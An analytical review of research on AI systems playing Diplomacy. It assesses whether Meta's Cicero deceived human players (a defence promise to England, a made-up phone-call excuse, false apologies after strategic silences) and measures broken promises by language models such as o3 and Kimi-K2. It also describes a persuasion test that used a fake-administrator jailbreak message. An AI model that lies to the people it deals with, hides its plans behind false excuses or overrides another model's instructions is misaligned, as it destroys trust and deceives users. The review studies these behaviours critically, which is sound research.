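In one case, a human player improved on Pholus's advice. The player, as Italy, had taken Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it again. When Russia asked about the attack, Pholus suggested evasive replies, such as "I thought you were lying". The player instead asked Turkey, which had a unit next to Warsaw, for support. Turkey agreed, and Italy kept the city. Gu and colleagues also found that Pholus sometimes recommended attacking a power with which the player wanted an alliance. They suspect that this advice served Cicero's aims better than the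 player's.

### Strong moves, or enough talk

There is a good case that Cicero won because of its strong moves. Diplodocus had already finished ahead of human players in games without messages, so this type of planning can beat people by itself. In the 2024 games, Cicero persuaded people half as often as they persuaded one another and still won most of the time. Players who used Cicero's messages without its moves gained no measurable advantage.

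Cicero's messages still had value, because a player who never answers in a game with private messages is an obvious target. Its neighbours can agree to attack it without losing an ally. Fluent, friendly and mostly sensible messages may be enough to prevent this, even if they rarely change anyone's mind. It seems most likely to me that Cicero needed to talk only about as well as an ordinary player, and that the rest of its success came from its planning. The evidence for this is indirect. The silent version did very badly in Meta's simulations, which supports this view, but the opponents there were unusually easy to win over.

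The games against people don't settle how much Cicero's messages helped, because the two experiments differ in several ways at once. In the league, one Cicero played six people who didn't know an AI was playing. In the 2024 games, two to four people who did know faced three to five Ciceros and had more time to negotiate. Neither experiment had people play a version of Cicero that chose its moves the same way but sent no messages.

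A better experiment would put one program among six people and vary its moves and its messages separately. The program would either use Cicero's planner or give the orders an ordinary human player would probably give. Either way, it would send Cicero's usual messages, fluent messages unrelated to its plans, or no messages. Researchers would randomly choose which of the six versions played and which power it got. The players would agree beforehand to games that might include a program, but they wouldn't be told which games did.

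Cicero's planner could choose the moves while its messages varied. If the moves explain everything, Cicero should score the same whatever it sends. If it only needs to be sociable, it should score lower when silent, but not when sending disconnected chatter. If the content of its messages matters, it should score higher with its usual messages than with the chatter. Comparing the planner with the ordinary orders, with the messages kept the same, would show how much the moves contribute. Telling the players at some tables which power is the program would measure the effect of disclosure.

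Measuring how much the messages helped would take many games. If scores vary by about 25 points from game to game, as in the simulations, you would need about 400 games with each of two versions to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between them. For a ten-point difference, you would need about 100 with each. Wongkamjan's group planned a follow-up in which Cicero would send people only messages about game actions, to see whether it still won as often. That is the right kind of comparison, but they planned only five to ten games.

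## Whether Cicero was honest

Cicero fits each message to its current plan, but it can change that plan afterwards. Its developers and their critics have drawn opposite conclusions about its honesty from this design and the games it played.

Bakhtin and colleagues write that they controlled Cicero's dialogue so that it would be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, one of the developers, went further in a 2022 Twitter post, writing that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab" and that all its messages correspond to actions it currently plans to take.

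Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) call Cicero "an expert liar" and accuse it of "premeditated deception" in *AI Deception*, a survey published in *Patterns* in 2024. The survey grew out of a critique of Meta's claims about Cicero. The researchers read game logs that Meta had released and say they found numerous examples of deception that the *Science* paper had not reported. They describe four cases, two of them taken from posts on Twitter, and don't estimate how often Cicero deceived people.

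Part of the disagreement is about what counts as deception. For Park and colleagues, an AI system deceives when it systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, whether or not it intends anything. They ask whether people would call the same behaviour deceptive in a human. Lewis's claim concerns only whether a message matched Cicero's plan when Cicero sent it. A program that made promises it planned to keep, then broke them when it found better moves, could pass his test and fail theirs on every turn.

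Park and colleagues also say that to commit honestly, a speaker must be sincere when making the commitment and must then keep it. Cicero clearly fails that standard, since its developers built almost nothing to make it keep its promises. But "premeditated" is a stronger charge, because it is about what Cicero was planning while it wrote its messages.

### Four ways to mislead an ally

A message can mislead an ally in at least four ways, and Cicero's planned orders at the time of writing are what tell them apart. In these invented examples, Cicero plays Italy in the deal over Munich:

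| What happened | Example | Planned orders when Cicero wrote | Final orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero stated an intention it never held | It says Piedmont is staying | Attack Marseilles | Attack Marseilles |
| Cicero changed its plan after a sincere message | It says Piedmont is staying | Piedmont stays | Attack Marseilles |
| Cicero left something out | It wishes France luck in Munich and doesn't mention Piedmont | Attack Marseilles | Attack Marseilles |
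| Cicero made a false statement with no plan behind it | It says it was asleep when France last wrote | Any | Any |

When Cicero says that its unit in Piedmont is staying and then attacks, the messages and orders look the same whether it lied or changed its plan. The sequence of messages may still make one explanation more likely, and Park and colleagues rely on this kind of evidence.

### The promise about the North Sea

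Park and colleagues' main example comes from game 438141, in which Cicero played France against people. They report that France and Germany agreed to invade the North Sea, from which a hostile fleet could threaten the English supply centres of London and Edinburgh. France then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England believed this, France told Germany that they were ready to attack.

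Park and colleagues argue that Cicero, playing France, can't simply have changed its mind, because it allied with England only after it had planned with Germany to betray England. This order of events rules out the possibility that Cicero made England a sincere promise and dropped it when Germany later made a better offer. But Cicero recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, so the plan could have turned friendly while Cicero was talking to England and hostile again afterwards. That would take two reversals, though, and nothing in the account points to them.

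A likelier explanation is that the honesty design didn't cover this promise. Cicero plans orders only for the current turn and the next, and "I'll defend you if someone attacks" doesn't correspond to any particular order. If the invasion was still a turn away, Cicero could have sent this assurance without contradicting its planned orders, and the filter that checks for contradictions would have had little to flag. The dialogue model also reads all of Cicero's conversations when it writes, so its input included the German plot, and it learned to write from people who sometimes play two neighbours against each other.

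If Cicero's orders for that turn already included a move against England, the promise was a lie and the design failed. That could happen too, since the contradiction filter missed some contradictory messages. It would be easier to tell which explanation is right if Park and colleagues had shown the messages alongside France's orders.

They also say that Cicero planned "in advance to build a fake alliance" so as to leave England undefended. Cicero's planner doesn't seem able to form a plan to win trust over several messages and then exploit it, because it considers messages only for their effect on the current turn. But Cicero could well have held a hostile plan while writing a friendly message, and that alone would count against Lewis's claim.

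Cicero finished that game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up, and Park and colleagues partly credit its deception. One game isn't enough to show that deception helped, and in the 2024 games Cicero often won without persuading many people.

### Agreements with England and Russia

In the same game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone, an area that both promised to keep their units out of. It soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. Park and colleagues present this as a betrayal, but don't claim that Cicero was insincere when it made the agreement.

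This looks like a change of plan. Cicero may well not have planned to enter the zone that turn, so the agreement would have matched its orders. But players normally make such agreements for several turns, and Cicero had no way to commit itself beyond the current one. Its proposal to Germany shows that it was willing to turn on England, but its orders would show whether it did.

In another game, Cicero played Austria and made a non-aggression agreement with the person playing Russia, then attacked. When Russia asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to take "the guaranteed gains in Turkey" and then stab Austria. Haydn Belfield posted this exchange on Twitter in 2022 and commented that Cicero seemed to have manipulated or deceived Russia and was now justifying it.

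Cicero certainly broke the agreement. Whether it lied when it made the agreement depends on its plan at that time, which the exchange doesn't show. Its later explanation reads like an account of its reasoning and may be close to the truth, because the planner does estimate how likely an ally is to attack. But the planner gives the dialogue model orders without the reasons for them, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that these intents gave them little control over how Cicero explained its actions. So the dialogue model probably wrote what a person in Austria's position would say, and nothing checked whether it was true.

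### The phone call

During one game, Meta's servers went down for ten minutes. Cicero was playing France, and when it came back, another player asked where it had been. Cicero replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Emily Dinan, one of the developers, posted the exchange on Twitter in 2022.

Cicero has no girlfriend, and Park and colleagues call the statement a bald-faced lie. They say it may have made the player trust Cicero more by making it seem human. In an appendix, they go further and attribute the excuse to Cicero's goal of winning the game through trust.

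The way Cicero works doesn't support that explanation. Its plans contain only orders, and no order corresponds to a phone call. People who vanish from online games often make excuses about their private lives, and a model trained on their messages will do the same. The developers knew about these made-up excuses and blocked some phrases to make them rarer. One filter selects messages that help Cicero's position, so an excuse might occasionally get through because it works. But that filter applies to only a minority of messages, and it predicts what the recipient will do on the board that turn.

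This is the clearest of the four cases, but Lewis's claim does not cover it because the excuse was not about Cicero's moves. It still counts against calling Cicero honest in the ordinary sense, because the player who asked came away with a false belief.

### The missing record of plans

Settling the other cases would require a log of the orders Cicero planned for itself and for the recipient, including those for the next turn, at the moment it sent each message. The drafts that the filters rejected and the times at which the plan changed would also help. If the log entry for the North Sea promise showed French orders against England, Cicero lied. If it showed friendly orders that changed ten messages later, Cicero broke a sincere promise. If it showed orders that had nothing to do with the North Sea, the promise was not based on any plan.

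Meta has published a set of games, Cicero's code, and the data behind the *Science* paper's figures and tables. It isn't clear that any of this includes Cicero's plan at the time of each message. Park and colleagues cite no such plans and argue instead from the sequence of messages, which they would hardly have needed to do if they had the plans.

The public record of game 438141 is also incomplete. According to Park and colleagues, it includes Cicero's dialogue with England, Germany and Russia, but not with Austria, Italy or Turkey. Meta asked players for consent before publishing their messages, which probably explains the gap. If a message from Italy changed Cicero's plan towards England, readers of the published game couldn't tell.

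Researchers could partly test whether the promise was a lie by replaying the game. They could give Cicero the board and the known messages up to the promise and have it plan its turn 100 times. The plans would differ because the planner includes some random draws. If Cicero planned to move against England in 95 of the runs, that would be good evidence of a lie. A 50-50 split would be inconclusive, and the missing conversations would weaken the result in either case.

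The researchers who ran the 2024 games logged 2,632 of Cicero's intents. Cicero sent 20,270 messages in those games, nearly eight for each logged intent, so the log is too coarse to check every message. Still, it shows that keeping such a record is practical.

### Broken commitments in the 2024 games

Bakhtin and colleagues did not report how often Cicero broke its word in its 40 league games. Their evidence that it was "largely honest" is its design and experts' ratings of draft messages. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* counts how often Cicero broke its word in the 24 games in which people knew that some of their opponents were programs.

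The researchers' software extracted the moves promised in each message and flagged a broken commitment if the sender's final orders didn't match. The researchers count this as deception even if the sender changed plans later without saying so, because the recipient may act on the old promise. Human players also marked the lies they told and the messages they suspected were lies.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Flagged as broken commitments | Marked as lies by the sender | Suspected by the recipient |
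|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 6,960 | 53 (0.8%) | – | 1,005 (14.4%) |
| Cicero to another Cicero | 13,319 | 77 (0.6%) | – | – |
| A person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 273 (5.3%) | – |
| A person to another person | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 45 (2.0%) | 162 (7.1%) |

People broke their commitments about twice as often per message as Cicero did when writing to people. But Cicero wrote nearly twice as many messages per player, about 205 a game to a person's 107, and harmless messages lower the rate. The difference per player was small, with about 1.3 flagged messages a game for each Cicero and about 1.4 for each person. The count per player seems fairer, because an opponent cares more about how many promises a player breaks than about how much harmless talk surrounds them.

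All these counts are rough. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, only 51% of the messages the software had flagged were real broken commitments, and it had found 71% of the real ones. The software detects only commitments to specific moves, so it misses a broken agreement to form an alliance. It would probably also have missed the demilitarised zone and the promise to defend England.

People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected one another, but this is weak evidence that it lied, because they were poor at detecting lies. Human players marked 45 of their own messages as lies. Players suspected 162 messages from other people, and only five of those were lies. If they had picked 162 messages at random, they would have caught about three. Players may also have distrusted anyone they thought was a program, and a message that mentions a move nobody made can look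 like a lie when it is only a mistake.

### Silence and apologies

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' stories about AI systems that surprised them, includes an account by Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who worked on Cicero. He says that Cicero generally would not lie about what it was doing, for strategic reasons. A player can lie only sparingly, because each lie makes the victim less willing to believe the next message. Meta's page about the game also describes honesty as a tactic.

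According to Zijlstra, Cicero usually hid a plan by going silent. Once it had decided to attack a player, or to do something the player would resent, it drafted messages that were honest about the plan. A filter that checked whether messages were strategically advantageous rejected all of them, so Cicero sent nothing. It also sometimes went silent when an ally rejected its proposal and suggested something worse for Cicero.

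If Cicero was still working with the player at the start of the next turn, it would often write something like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time" and add that it would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra thinks it learned this from the training games, where people say such things after a silence. The apology worked surprisingly well, provided Cicero didn't repeat it with the same player. The victim often forgave what looked like an accident and kept cooperating, and by then Cicero had a better position.

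The silence is an omission that fits the design, since Cicero never states a false intention. But Cicero updates its plan whenever a message arrives, so its apology, "I didn't see it", was false unless the message came in the last seconds of the turn. The apology is the same kind of falsehood as the phone call, but it did more damage because it prolonged an alliance that the victim might have ended.

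A count of broken commitments would miss all of this, because a player makes no commitment by staying silent or by making an excuse for last turn's move.

Dharna and colleagues overstate Cicero's role when they conclude that it learned to exploit features of the negotiation phase. The developers built the filter that caused the silences, and the apology came from imitating people. As far as Zijlstra's account goes, no one rewarded Cicero for combining the two. His description of the filter is also simpler than the published one. In the published version, the filter never discards every draft, so other filters must have rejected the rest. He gives no figures, so it is hard to say how common the pattern was.

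Zijlstra also describes a betrayal by Diplodocus, Meta's program for games without messages. It played Italy and he played Austria. Diplodocus took one of his home centres early on, then repeatedly supported his units when they didn't need it, which he read as an offer to work together. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. The planning that Cicero shares with Diplodocus can evidently produce a friendly approach followed by an attack without a dialogue model.

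### What the players had agreed to

The rules of Diplomacy allow all of this. Meta tells newcomers that players "can misrepresent their plans and double-deal", and anyone who joins a game accepts that. A player who loses London to a lying ally has no moral complaint if the ally is human, and probably has none if it is a program, as long as they knew it was a program.

This is a good answer to the charge that Cicero wronged England by breaking its word, but it doesn't make Cicero honest. A lie that the rules allow is still a lie, and Meta chose to advertise Cicero's honesty. It also doesn't address the main worry of Park and colleagues, which is less about the players than about techniques from Cicero spreading to other systems. They suggest that an ethics board might have steered Meta towards a collaborative game. But a purely collaborative game would not have tested whether a program can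 build trust with people who have reason to distrust everyone, which is what Meta wanted to study.

The permission to lie covers moves and alliances, but it is much more doubtful that it covers an opponent's identity. The league players did not know that one of their opponents was a program. According to the supplement to the *Science* paper, webDiplomacy tells users that it takes part in AI research and that certain game modes let them play against AI agents. A player who read this could reasonably conclude that the other modes had only people in them, so reading it doesn't amount to consenting to play a concealed program in an ordinary league game.

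After the experiments ended, Meta told all the participants that they had played an AI, asked who would let it publish their conversations with Cicero, and offered ways to contact the researchers. That was a reasonable remedy for a small harm, since the players had spent at most a few evenings playing an opponent they might have declined. But by then they could no longer decline, and 45 of the 82 had played Cicero more than once.

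Meta did not tell players that Cicero was a program because it thought people would treat a known program differently. Results from the 2024 games suggest they do. People marked 5.3% of their own messages to Cicero as lies, against 2.0% of their messages to one another, even though they could only guess which opponents were programs. This supports Meta's case that disclosure would have distorted the test, but it also supports the players' side, because it shows that the information mattered to how they would have chosen to play.

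The researchers could have asked for consent in advance without identifying Cicero, by telling the league that some games over the next two months might include a program. Some players would have tried to identify it, but players in Meta's earlier experiments often failed to. The supplement itself mentions, as one protection against manipulative programs, laws that require bots to identify themselves in commercial and political settings. Park and colleagues want such laws to go further, so that people can always tell when they are dealing with an AI system.

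## General-purpose language models playing one another

General-purpose language models lack Cicero's planner and its training on human games, but they can play if a program describes the board in words and relays their messages and orders. Researchers can then cheaply run whole games among models. The notes models write about their plans as they play also provide evidence of intent that the public records of Cicero's games seem to lack.

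### The exhibition games of June 2025

In June 2025, Every, a company that publishes a newsletter and makes software, began streaming games of Diplomacy between language models. Every's *AI Diplomacy* lists 18 models, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Seven played at a time, and in each negotiation phase a model could send up to five messages, privately or to everyone. Alex Duffy, who built the game, wanted to know whether models designed as faithful assistants would keep their word when they had to compete.

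Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You* (2025) describes o3 as a patient deceiver. In one game, o3 played Italy and told Gemini 2.5 Pro, which played Germany, that they were allies while secretly working towards Germany's downfall. It kept up different stories for different players for more than 40 game years. In another sequence, Gemini looked likely to win, and o3 led a coalition to stop it while secretly protecting Germany from elimination. o3 then won.

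The Claude models preferred peace even when it meant certain defeat. R1 opened one game with an unprovoked threat to an opponent, "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight."

According to Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy*, a news report based on Duffy's account, o3 won far more games than any other model. In one game, Claude began as an ally of Gemini, but o3 persuaded it to change sides with the prospect of a four-way draw, then eliminated Claude and won. In another, o3 wrote in its private diary that it had deliberately misled Germany and was ready to "exploit German collapse".

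The diary entry is a single entry from one game, and it is the sender's own account, like the marks that human players put on their lies in the games Peskov and colleagues recorded.

### What a few games can establish

Firstpost reports 15 runs, while Every reports dozens of games. Fifteen games have 105 seats, so if the 18 models shared them equally, each played about six times. A model of average strength, with a one-in-seven chance of winning each game, would have a 40% chance of winning none of its six games and a 21% chance of winning at least two.

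Betrayals are as hard to judge from so few games. A player that betrayed an ally in one game out of three would have about a 9% chance of betraying no one in six games. If all 18 models played like that, one or two would probably look peaceful by luck. The impression of Claude is somewhat better supported, because three Claude models took part and Every describes the same preference in all of them.

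A model's results and behavior also depend on the power it plays and on its opponents. In the 2024 games with Cicero, people did far better as France than as Austria. Every noticed that R1 changed its personality with the country it was playing, so its threat about the Black Sea may reflect that role and not how R1 behaves in general. o3 could deceive Germany for decades only because Gemini, which was playing Germany, kept believing it. People who retell games also choose the dramatic ones, so they would be less likely to describe a game in which o3 kept a promise from 1905 to 1930.

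### Playing from a written board

Earlier language-model players had to be adapted to Diplomacy. Guan and colleagues' Richelieu (2024) improved by playing itself and learning from a memory of past games, and DipLLM's developers gave it a small amount of extra training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), Duffy, Paech and colleagues set out to test models as their developers release them. AAAI, a large AI conference, published a revised version in 2026.

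Their software describes the board to the model in text, territory by territory. For an Italian army in Venice, the text lists the neighbouring provinces and who controls them, the nearest foreign units, the nearest supply centres Italy doesn't own, and the route to each. The software calculates the routes, so the model doesn't have to work out, for example, that an army can't cross the Adriatic by itself. The model also receives its own goals, a private diary, a record of everyone's recent orders, and its current rating of every other power on a five-step scale from "Enemy" to "Ally".

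Each turn has three rounds of negotiation, in which all seven models send messages simultaneously. After each round, each model writes itself a summary, because it won't see the full negotiations again when it chooses its orders. The instructions require the summary to cover the agreements it has made, the moves it intends and "whether you intend to fulfil them". The model then writes its orders. If it takes longer than 30 seconds or writes an invalid order, the software prompts it again, and if that fails too, the unit holds.

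The models still made many mistakes. The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of their orders, depending on the model. They were especially weak at support orders, which they seldom used and often got wrong. Duffy and colleagues added an explanation of support and twelve examples, which improved the success of ordinary moves but had little effect on support orders.

The models' play depended heavily on their instructions, so games played under only one set could give a misleading impression of how aggressive a model was. Even the simplest set gives "world domination" as the goal and includes the advice "Expand aggressively". Under an early version, Mistral-Small, a small model from the French company Mistral, ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time. The researchers rewrote the instructions three times in increasingly strong language, and the last version included the line "HOLDS =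 0% WIN RATE". Mistral-Small then held only 24.1% of the time. Devstral-Small, another small Mistral model, won nine games out of ten as France with the strongest instructions, compared with three out of ten before.

If Every used similar instructions for its exhibition, the Claude models kept the peace despite being told to expand. That would make their behaviour more interesting, but Claude might still play very differently under another prompt.

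### How well the models played

For the main comparison, every tested model played France against six copies of Devstral-Small in 20 games that ended in 1925 at the latest. This removes the luck of drawing a good or bad power, at the price of testing only one power against one rather weak opponent. The score is

years survived + supply centres + (if the model wins) the number of years left

The published scores imply that years count from 1900. If France survives until 1925 with eight centres, it scores 25 + 8 = 33. If it wins in 1920 with 18 centres, it scores 25 + 18 + 5 = 48.

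| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Mistral-Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

The score rewards survival heavily. Gemma's 29.4 is what France gets for reaching 1925 with four or five centres, having gained hardly any in 25 years. The table shows seven of the twelve models with published scores. The paper gives the number of models evaluated as 13 in one place and 16 in another. Larger models generally did better, though Llama 3.3 beat the much larger Qwen3. The top five of the twelve are within about two points of one another, well inside the margins of error.

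Other powers rated o3 more warmly than they did the Chinese model Kimi-K2, which scored almost as well. Duffy and colleagues suspected that good relations might hold a player back by making it reluctant to take centres from friends. When they reran the comparison without messages, o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew from 0.65 points to 3.1.

This fits their idea, but the evidence is weak. The lead is statistically significant without messages (p = 0.021) but not with them (p = 0.79), yet that doesn't make the change in the lead significant. Based on the two p-values, the change of about 2.5 points has a standard error of about 2.8, so luck could easily produce it. Kimi-K2's threats may also have helped it in the games with messages, which would narrow the gap without any reluctance on o3's part.

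The ratings support one impression from the exhibition. As most models gained supply centres, they increasingly rated the other powers as enemies, while the other powers' ratings of them stayed closer to neutral. The exception was Claude Opus 4, whose ratings of the others did not fall steeply as it grew. Claude could still have attacked powers it rated as friends, but the pattern appears across many positions, not just in one memorable game.

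Ratings also show how often two models agree about their relationship. GPT-4o rated the other power lower than that power rated it in over 40% of cases, for example by treating a neutral neighbour as an enemy. Llama 4 Maverick rated the other power higher about as often. Kimi-K2, Grok 4 and DeepSeek's model matched the other side's rating 60% to 70% of the time. An alliance that only one partner believes in is easy to betray, and it can also collapse without any betrayal when the less committed partner acts on the view it already held.

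### Promises checked against orders

To measure reliability, Duffy and colleagues followed four models through eight games each, again as France. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as a judge in two stages. In the first, GPT-4o searches France's messages for promises and sorts them into four types: defence (a non-aggression pact or an offer of protection), neutrality (staying out of a conflict), offence (attacking together) and support (backing another unit's move). If there are several possible promises, the researchers keep the one the judge is most confident about.

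In the second stage, GPT-4o compares the promise with France's next orders and decides whether France kept it. Attacking the recipient, or supporting someone else's attack on it, breaks a non-aggression pact. Failing to provide promised support also counts as a breach.

The table gives the share of promises that the judge found broken. The figures in brackets are the share of each model's promises that were of that type. The last column is an average weighted by the bracketed figures.

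| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Offence | Support | All promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% (14.7%) | 10.4% (41.8%) | 59.8% (25.2%) | 65.8% (18.3%) | about 34% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% (7.9%) | 25.3% (48.8%) | 62.3% (25.6%) | 74.4% (17.7%) | about 44% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% (27.8%) | 23.2% (31.9%) | 78.1% (5.4%) | 76.0% (35.0%) | about 46% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% (13.3%) | 29.9% (30.4%) | 61.6% (47.9%) | 71.8% (8.4%) | about 51% |

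All four models broke most of their promises to attack together or give support, with rates between 60% and 78%. They kept most of their promises to leave others alone, though the lowest rate, for Kimi-K2's defence promises, was about half. Kimi-K2 made far more offence promises than the other models, but this explains little of its poor record. With Gemini's mix of promises, it would still have broken about 48%.

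These rates are the share of promises that players broke, so they are not directly comparable with the much lower share of messages, roughly 5%, that people marked as lies. A player who sends a hundred messages, makes four promises and breaks two has a breach rate of 50% by this measure and 2% per message.

Duffy and colleagues read the pattern as a sign that models understand strategic trade-offs, since neutrality is easy to promise and honour, while supporting an ally ties up a unit that could be taking centres. That reading is sensible, particularly for models instructed to expand, but a more mundane explanation is also possible. A unit can keep a promise of neutrality by holding, and many of these models hold over half the time anyway. Keeping a promise of support requires a precise order that names the ally's unit and its destination. A model could therefore look faithful about neutrality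 and treacherous about support without having any attitude to its promises.

### A lie, a change of plan or a faulty order

The paper describes its method as a way to detect and quantify deceptive behaviour. The judge, however, sees what France promised and ordered, and nothing about what France intended. It is told to say whether a breach happened under pressure, to exploit an opportunity, as part of a long-term plan or for no clear reason, but it can only guess from this evidence.

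At least some of the support promises probably failed because the model didn't write a valid order. Each model receives a list of possible orders that includes support for its own units but not for other powers' units. The instructions tell the model to work out those support orders from which units are adjacent. So the promises that allies care about most depend on the one kind of order that the software doesn't list, and the models are bad at support orders to begin with. If France writes an invalid order to support Italy, and a second attempt also fails, the French unit holds, so France appears to the judge to have done nothing.

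The judge's instructions also define promises broadly, counting phrases such as "Let's…" and "We should…" as implicit agreements. If France writes "We should hit Munich together", Italy declines, and France then does something else, the judge may record that France broke a promise. The same can happen when France offers support for next year, because the judge checks only the orders that follow immediately.

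It is also unclear how often the judge is right. Duffy and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o, which differed only in their randomness settings, on 50 messages and found 84% agreement, with a kappa of 0.5. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce, so these figures imply that chance alone would have given about 68%. This shows that GPT-4o is moderately consistent with itself, but people might have judged the messages differently.

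The existing game logs contain better evidence, so no new games would be needed. After each round of negotiation, each model writes down its intentions, including whether it means to keep its agreements, and then sends more messages in the next round. One could compare the recorded intention with the message that follows it and with the final order to separate lies from changes of plan, as a log of Cicero's plans would. The notes would also help identify faulty orders. If a model playing Italy notes that it will support the French attack on Munich, tells France so, and then writes an invalid support order, GPT-4o would mark a broken promise, but the notes would show that the model had meant to keep it. However, the notes are also text the model has produced, and may not reflect whatever determines its orders. The instructions also suggest breaking agreements to the model by asking about it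 every round. Human players' marks on their own lies have the same limits, but researchers have still found them useful.

An easier test would be to add support for foreign units to the list of possible orders. If the share of support promises that models broke then fell from about 70% to 30%, most of the earlier breaches were mistakes. If it did not change, the models were choosing to use their units elsewhere.

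Repeated games in which models announce a move and then choose one of two or three actions are easier to score than Diplomacy, because a model can't break its announcement by misspelling an order or forgetting which provinces are adjacent. The 2026 studies of broken announcements in such games can therefore rule out these mistakes, but without a record of intent they can't distinguish a lie from a change of mind.

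### Two agreements made by Kimi-K2

Duffy and colleagues also describe two of Kimi-K2's games in detail. In one, Kimi-K2 played France against an Italy run by Devstral-Small. In Fall 1906 France threatened to attack unless Italy withdrew its armies from Tyrolia and Venice. In return, it offered to move its own army from Piedmont to Tuscany and "discuss a DMZ [demilitarised zone] in the Alps". Italy complied, but France invaded in Spring 1908, writing in its private diary that the army in Tuscany "is positioned to threaten Italy" and could go on to Rome.

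The researchers call this a betrayal of the agreement, and Italy had reason to feel cheated. But France had promised only to move to Tuscany, which is next to Rome, and to talk. The diary extract dates from the attack, over a year after the ultimatum, so it shows France's intentions only at that point. The diary entries from 1906 would show whether France meant the peace when it offered it.

In the other game, Kimi-K2 played Turkey and o3 played Russia. In Fall 1903 o3 demanded Constantinople in exchange for a ceasefire. Kimi-K2 agreed, although it could have defended itself, and in the next turn Russia took Constantinople and attacked Ankara as well. By Fall 1905 Turkey had one fleet left. Russia asked Turkey to disband it, promising an "honourable exit" and no trouble in future games. Kimi-K2 accepted and also shared intelligence about Italy's plans.

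Duffy and colleagues infer from these games that Kimi-K2 bullies weaker models and submits to stronger ones. Its position on the board could explain the difference just as well. Kimi-K2 played a large France facing a weak neighbour in the first game and a Turkey under attack in the second. To show that it was responding to the opponent's strength, the researchers would have to give it the same position against both models, preferably many times, and they already have a method for doing so.

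### Talking an enemy round

In Critical State Analysis, researchers replay a single turn from a saved position instead of a whole game. This takes about one eightieth of the computing that complete games need, so they can repeat the turn dozens of times while changing one thing.

Duffy and colleagues set up a position in Spring 1920 in which the other six powers, all played by Mistral-Small, regarded Turkey as an enemy. Turkey, played by R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4.1-mini, had one turn of negotiation to improve relations, using a method the researchers chose. The methods were reasoning, a sincere apology, lying, an appeal to empathy, an appeal to fairness, and a "jailbreak", a message that tries to override the recipient's instructions. The jailbreak posed as a compulsory command from an administrator and required the recipient to answer "Yes, my liege". The researchers ran each method 20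 times with each of the three models and counted a success whenever another power raised its rating of Turkey above "Enemy".

The jailbreak succeeded 31% of the time and lies succeeded 11% of the time. Sincere apologies also worked far better than reasoning or appeals to empathy and fairness. Duffy and colleagues could not distinguish the success rates of reasoning and these appeals from zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1 were the best persuaders, while GPT-4.1-mini almost never succeeded without the jailbreak.

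The researchers chose the lies, so the test doesn't show whether these models would lie of their own accord. It does show that a false message can influence a model that hasn't been warned. The size of the effect is less clear, because success meant a change in a label. Mistral-Small could upgrade Turkey from "Enemy" to "Unfriendly" and still attack it that same turn. As France, Mistral-Small also broke about three-quarters of its promises of support, so its declarations of friendship may be unreliable. A stricter test would count the attacks on Turkey in the orders that followed.

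Duffy and colleagues acknowledge that all six targets were copies of one small model, and they leave open whether other models would be as easy to sway. The 31% figure may not hold for a current frontier model, and reasoned argument may work better on people than it did on these copies.

### How models' negotiating style differs from people's

Besides measuring how often models betray their allies, researchers have studied how they talk. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* sorts negotiation into eight tactics, based on Aristotle's distinction between appeals to credibility, logic and emotion. It first tests which tactics correlate with success among people, then whether models use them in the same proportions as people do.

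The roughly 4,000 human games from webDiplomacy were too many to label by hand, so the researchers used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to label the messages. To check it, three of the researchers labelled 128 messages. Their agreement was 0.68 on Gwet's AC1, a measure that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. Of the three models tried, Qwen3-8B, given definitions and eight examples, agreed most with their labels, though the agreement was only moderate on average. It identified compliments and apologies easily and had the most trouble with personal thoughts. Paid crowd workers agreed with the three researchers less than the model did.

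The judge then labelled the webDiplomacy messages, and the researchers compared each player's use of a tactic with the number of centres the player gained that year:

| Tactic | What it covers | Correlation with centres gained |
|---|---|---|
| Game moves | Plans and goals for particular moves | 0.24 |
| Rapport | Building trust with the recipient | 0.20 |
| Sharing information | News about what other powers have done or plan | 0.18 |
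| Reasoning | Speculation and justification of moves | 0.18 |
| Apologies | Regret about past moves | 0.18 |
| Compliments | Praise for the recipient or their moves | 0.15 |
| Reassurance | Support for the recipient's position | 0.15 |
| Personal thoughts | Opinions and feelings | 0.13 |

A correlation of 0.24 means talk about moves accounts for less than 6% of the variation in gains. When the researchers used the tactics to predict whether a player would gain centres, they were right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

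All eight correlations are positive, including the one for apologies, which suggests that the amount of talk matters more than the kind. Players who wrote more sentences used more of every tactic, with correlations of 0.83 or higher. After adjusting for this, the researchers still found an association. They also found that eventual winners used more tactics than losers even when both held the same number of centres.

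This doesn't show that talking wins centres, because a player whose alliance is going well has more to arrange, and fewer players will answer one who is about to lose. Meta's simulations did test cause and effect, and Cicero scored more just by writing more, but its opponents were imitation agents known to be easily swayed by friendly messages.

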